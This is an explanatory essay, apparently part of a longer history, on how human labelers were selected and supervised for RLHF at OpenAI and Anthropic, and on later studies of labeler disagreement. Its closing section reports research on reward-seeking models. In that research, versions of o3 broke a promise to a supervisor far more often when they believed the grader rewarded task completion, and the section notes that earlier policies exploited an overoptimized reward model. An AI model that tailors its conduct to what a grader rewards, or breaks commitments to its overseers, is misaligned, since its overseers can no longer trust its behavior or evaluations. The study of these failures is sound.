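These labelers preferred summaries from the new policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate reference summaries. A new policy with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%, but labelers liked longer summaries and it had learned to write close to the maximum length. Adjusting for length lowered this to about 65%.

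As in 2019, the policy had an advantage because the workforce that had trained it also judged it. But labelers agreed with researchers on 73% ± 3% of these evaluations, as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers therefore had better grounds than in 2019 for thinking that a policy the labelers preferred was also better by the researchers' own standard.

The policies did not learn to simply copy text from the posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's pairs of adjacent words that appeared in the same order in the post. This share was 46% for the larger policy and 49% for a model of the same size that had only imitated reference summaries.

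Even with careful labeling, the reward model became unreliable when the researchers optimized too strongly against it. As they weakened the KL penalty, summaries improved at first and then became worse, while the reward model predicted that labelers would like them more and more. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, one such policy began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", in a style no labeler had endorsed.

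The reward model also exaggerated the labelers' preference for longer summaries. The researchers had some labelers improve existing summaries and others compare the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score less than two thirds of the time. In 2019, Ziergler and colleagues had suggested asking labelers for corrections, but here the researchers used the corrections only to test the reward model.

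### Lead-3, checked this time

On news articles, the new labelers gave lead-3 an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, and longer summaries cover more, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that it would still have scored 5.68 at the same length.

The researchers reviewed the labelers' judgments, read their explanations, and concluded that the judgments were reasonable. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated lead-3 (the article's first three sentences) at least 3 points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. This is likely because the reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

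The 2019 instructions had also ruled out added information, so following them could have led a conscientious labeler to prefer lead-3. The check doesn't show how common such faults are across the dataset, because it covered only the summaries that had lost most heavily.

Summaries copied from Reddit posts did poorly in 2020 because they could be accurate and still miss the main point. One post opened with a greeting and a remark that the writer's relationship had been great, then described a boyfriend who neglected his studies and his girlfriend for a video game. Labelers gave its first two sentences, used as a summary, 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall.

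The 2019 labelers may have been checking for copying and little else, but their instructions also differed from those used in 2020. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it had "only asked them to ensure accuracy", which slightly understated what it had asked for. The 2020 instructions, by contrast, put representing the post first.

The summaries being compared had also changed. For the 2020 project, researchers removed reference summaries shorter than 24 tokens because they found that very short ones were usually poor, and their copied baselines included just the title or the first two sentences. In 2019, lead-3 was compared with reference summaries that had not been filtered this way. The shortcut is still a reasonable explanation for the Reddit results, but brief instructions and weak reference summaries could have produced some of the same preference in labelers who were doing their best.

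### Did closer contact cause the improvement?

Stiennon and colleagues credit their procedure for the high agreement, plausibly, since a larger model can't by itself make two people agree. But they did not test the parts of the procedure separately, so the cause could be the labelers' training, the clearer instructions, the slower pace or the dismissals. Some of these also depended on one another. For example, researchers could discuss past disagreements with labelers only if model training wasn't waiting for new labels.

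It is harder to show that better agreement produced better summaries, because so much else changed at the same time.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policy | GPT-2, without training on summaries | A model already trained to imitate reference summaries |
| Collection | Mostly online | Batched |
| Question | Best of four | Better of two, with confidence |
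| Quality control | Run by Scale, with hidden benchmarks | Run by the researchers |

The larger 2020 policy clearly beat the smaller one, although both learned from the same labelers, so model size matters on its own. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction with another family of models, also found that quality rose with size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

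Wholesale copying may have ended in 2020 because all of that year's policies first learned to imitate reference summaries, and a KL penalty then kept them close to that starting point. In 2019, the one policy that started this way copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, although it learned from the same distrusted labelers as the others. The 2020 policies might have avoided wholesale copying with the old labelers too.

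The researchers also tried to clean the data, but leaving out labelers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, and removing low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Labels from someone who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still contain useful information, and discarding them loses that information. Doubling the number of labels improved the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8.

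Everyone in the comparison had passed the training, and the worst labelers had already lost their jobs. The result therefore shows that filtering a selected group further was useless, not that anyone could have done the labeling. The 2019 worry was about a group whose standard might differ from the researchers' altogether. OpenAI did not test this directly. To do so, it could have had closely and loosely supervised labelers judge the same summaries, then trained the same model on each group's judgments.

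Such an experiment would have been expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of researchers' time. They published 64,832 comparisons. Even if the labelers spent only 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken almost two minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for a pair of video clips in 2017.

For the same reason, the researchers never paid labelers to spend as much time writing summaries for a model to imitate as they spent comparing them. The models that their policies beat had learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Trained, paid writers might have produced much better examples. The project therefore shows that comparisons by carefully trained labelers improved on summaries by untrained Reddit users, but it does not show whether the labelers' time was better spent comparing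 summaries than writing them.

### Agreement with whom?

The paper defines its task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and says the researchers hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. By that standard, 77% agreement is a success. But a labeler who saw something the researchers had missed would have been counted as wrong, and then corrected in training or possibly dismissed. High agreement shows that labelers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, but it doesn't show whether that idea was sound.

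The objection has limited force for summaries of Reddit posts, since most people want roughly the same thing from them. The labelers also influenced the researchers. Early labelers' disagreements helped shape the instructions, and their explanations helped persuade the researchers that the news highlights were poor.

Selecting labelers who agree with the researchers matters more for questions on which people differ for good reasons. For such tasks, Stiennon and colleagues write, it is probably inappropriate to treat researchers' labels as the "gold standard". They propose that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and also work as labelers. Both parts are necessary, because a company that hires people from those groups but keeps only the ones who agree with its researchers will get much the same labels from a more varied workforce.

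## What later training pipelines kept and changed, 2021–2026

OpenAI soon had to choose labelers for an assistant that writes stories, gives advice and answers political questions. People differ more in what they want from these tasks than in what they want from summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to follow customers' instructions. They hired about 40 labelers to supply the judgments and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

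### InstructGPT's labelers

Much of the procedure came from the 2020 summarization project, which the researchers cite as their model for working closely with labelers.

| Practice in 2022 | Compared with 2020 |
|---|---|
| Recruiting through Upwork and Scale | Inherited |
| Onboarding, detailed instructions and a shared chat room | Inherited |
| One labeler for most comparisons, to save money | Inherited |
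| Selecting people who agree with the researchers | Altered: now part of a screening test, with a soft cutoff of 75% |
| Comparing outputs | Altered: labelers ranked four to nine at a time instead of two |
| Judging particular qualities | Altered: eleven yes/no questions about each output, plus an overall score |
| Testing how candidates handle sensitive content | New |
| Having labelers write the answers that the model first imitates | New |
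| Evaluation by people who supplied no training data | New |

The screening test had four parts. Candidates flagged text that might upset people, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and ranked several outputs by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this for many groups but says it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates to assess themselves, which is a weak substitute for belonging to those groups.

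Ranking saved labelers reading time, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons at once. Those comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

The researchers first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. They instead asked yes/no questions about things a labeler could see, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These questions resemble the narrower ones that Ziegler and colleagues recommended in 2019.

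The 2020 research left open whether training on comparisons would also improve on imitating paid writing, because its imitation-only models had learned from Reddit users' own summaries. Labelers later preferred the largest InstructGPT policy 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate written answers, most of which responded to prompts written by labelers. Comparisons therefore improved on paid writing too, though the experiment did not equalize the hours spent on each kind of work.

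### Would other labelers agree?

OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors so that the labelers who had trained the policy would not be its only judges. It did not screen the second group or use their answers for training. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did.

The unscreened labelers also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time against 72.6% ± 1.5% for the screened group. Screening evidently did not raise agreement among labelers. It may still have served its purpose, since the researchers had selected people who noticed offensive text and agreed with the researchers' own judgments. Ouyang and colleagues compare these rates with the 73% agreement among researchers in 2020. The closer comparison is the 69% agreement between two labelers that year, though the tasks differed and InstructGPT's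 labelers could rank outputs as tied.

In another test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Guessing gives 50%, so about seven eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new people. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked under the same researchers, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

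### Instructions that changed the model

While training InstructGPT, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the qualities they say they really cared about. Teaching a model to refuse requests involved design decisions they preferred to postpone. InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, as would be expected if labelers had followed the training instructions.

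The instructions may also have had a smaller side effect. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated an answer with a list of the factors involved and a statement that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect such answers arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

Ouyang and colleagues traced the preferences the model had learned to labelers, researchers and customers, but did not claim that any of these groups was the right source. The labelers' choices reflected their instructions, the fact that they were paid and who was paying them. The researchers had written those instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers had supplied most of the prompts for the rankings, and labelers had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. For most of the project,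 OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward those employees' networks.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%, and about three quarters were under 35. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, though unhappy labelers may have been less likely to reply.

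### Anthropic's lighter touch

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the labelers at Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, and showed that the company could do without much of this supervision. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both this paper and the 2017 one.

Anthropic's labelers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and continued with the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it gave them worked examples and discussed difficult cases with its regular labelers on Slack.

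Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork. The researchers read samples of conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific labelers, who had produced about 80% of the data, rather than selecting people by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be good judges of the replies.

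When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the labelers about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.26, about half the 2020 figure of 0.54. They suspected these comparisons were harder than average, because the reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set.

The researchers accepted such a low rate for several reasons. In an open conversation, the labeler chooses the subject, so researchers can't easily prepare a set of questions with known answers. Labelers who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to compare, so selecting by agreement could have removed some of the best people. The researchers also tried having labelers review each other's conversations, but the scores matched their own impressions poorly. They expected a large, varied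 dataset to be about as useful as a smaller one they had checked more thoroughly.

The results partly support them. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, probably because it averaged out many individual mistakes. It also chose the better reply in 86% of a separate set of comparisons that the researchers wrote.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most labelers share. The reward model's worst errors on that set were all failures of honesty. In one, it scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections, with the wrong number of electors, far higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. Bai and colleagues had told labelers that lying isn't helpful and that the model often invented web addresses, yet labelers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Checking a link takes a few extra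 seconds, and the extra time needed for checking was also the suspected problem with paraphrased summaries in 2019.

Anthropic also trained on some corrections, whereas OpenAI had used corrections only for testing. Late in the project, Upwork labelers could edit a reply, and Anthropic added the edited version to the data as preferred over the original. Less than 10% of the comparisons from that stage involved such edits.

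Low agreement can also come from asking people to weigh too much at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two replies. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, and they also agreed more often with the researchers. This supports the 2019 diagnosis that some labelers who seemed bad just had different priorities.

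### What others learned from the 2020 comparisons

OpenAI released its 2020 comparisons with an identifier for each labeler, and researchers still use the data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports a reproduction that used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The result shows that the old labels can train a policy that a language model rates highly, but it does not show whether new labelers would make the same choices as the old ones.

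Other researchers have used the identifiers to study disagreement. The usual reward model assumes that every labeler has the same underlying preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out. One way to relax this is to give each labeler a reliability number k:

$$P(\text{output 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If two outputs' scores differ by 1, someone with k = 2 picks the better output 88% of the time, while someone with k = 0 guesses. Varying k allows for differences in carelessness but not in taste, because everyone still shares the same scores. A model that allows for taste needs different scores for different people or groups. Its builders then have to decide whether the policy should serve the average person, a particular group or each user separately.

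In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in taste among the five most active 2020 labelers. At least one labeler disagreed with the others on 49% of comparisons, and at least 30% of them opposed the majority on 27%. But each labeler matched the majority 81–87% of the time, and reward models fitted to individuals did little better than a shared one. The same methods helped a great deal on artificial data with deliberately opposed preferences.

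The result suggests that these labelers had few stable differences in taste, but the researchers couldn't separate taste from inconsistency because they had no repeated answers from the same person to the same question. OpenAI had also trained the labelers to apply its own researchers' standard and dismissed the weakest, which makes them a poor group in which to look for differences. *LoRe* (2025), which proposes another way to fit reward models to individuals, describes its test on this dataset as a task with "real users", but the labelers were contractors hired to judge summaries for OpenAI.

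In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 of the labelers into two groups according to their preferences. Separate reward models for the two groups predicted their choices with 53.2% and 52.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. The researchers conclude that grouping helps, but all three models were barely better than guessing, so the differences are weak evidence about the labelers.

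Such studies address part of the criticism Casper and colleagues made in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that it is hard to choose representative labelers and get good feedback from them. Casper and colleagues also asked companies to disclose how they select and train labelers and check their work. Researchers now have several ways to model disagreement, but these can't make up for missing information about who the labelers were, and researchers still need data from companies or volunteers. According to Dong and colleagues, the available datasets of real people's judgments either cover a narrow task, as the 2020 comparisons do, or contain too few answers per person.

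### From labelers to automated graders

General labelers are also less useful when a task requires expertise they lack. Even in 2022, OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip such tasks. In June 2025, days after Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale. OpenAI had reportedly begun withdrawing before that deal, as it looked for suppliers of more specialized data.

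For simpler judgments, a language model can replace the labeler. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) includes a prompt for judging summaries with a model. The prompt defines a good summary in terms of essence and purpose, much as OpenAI's 2020 instructions to labelers did, and explains coherence, accuracy and coverage. Using a model avoids the risk of a labeler rushing, but it also removes the chance to ask researchers in a chat room about anything the instructions leave out.

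Automated grading does not remove the 2019 problem of policies that learn to please whoever judges them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger form of it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

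The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behavior. They kept the claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognize that it was being tested.

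They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

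The copying policies of 2019 don't need this explanation, because training could make copying common whether or not GPT-2 represented anything about the labelers. The remedies of 2020 would not reliably catch the newer problem, because a labeler who agreed perfectly with the researchers would give full marks to a model that had correctly predicted what the labeler wanted. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, warned in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).
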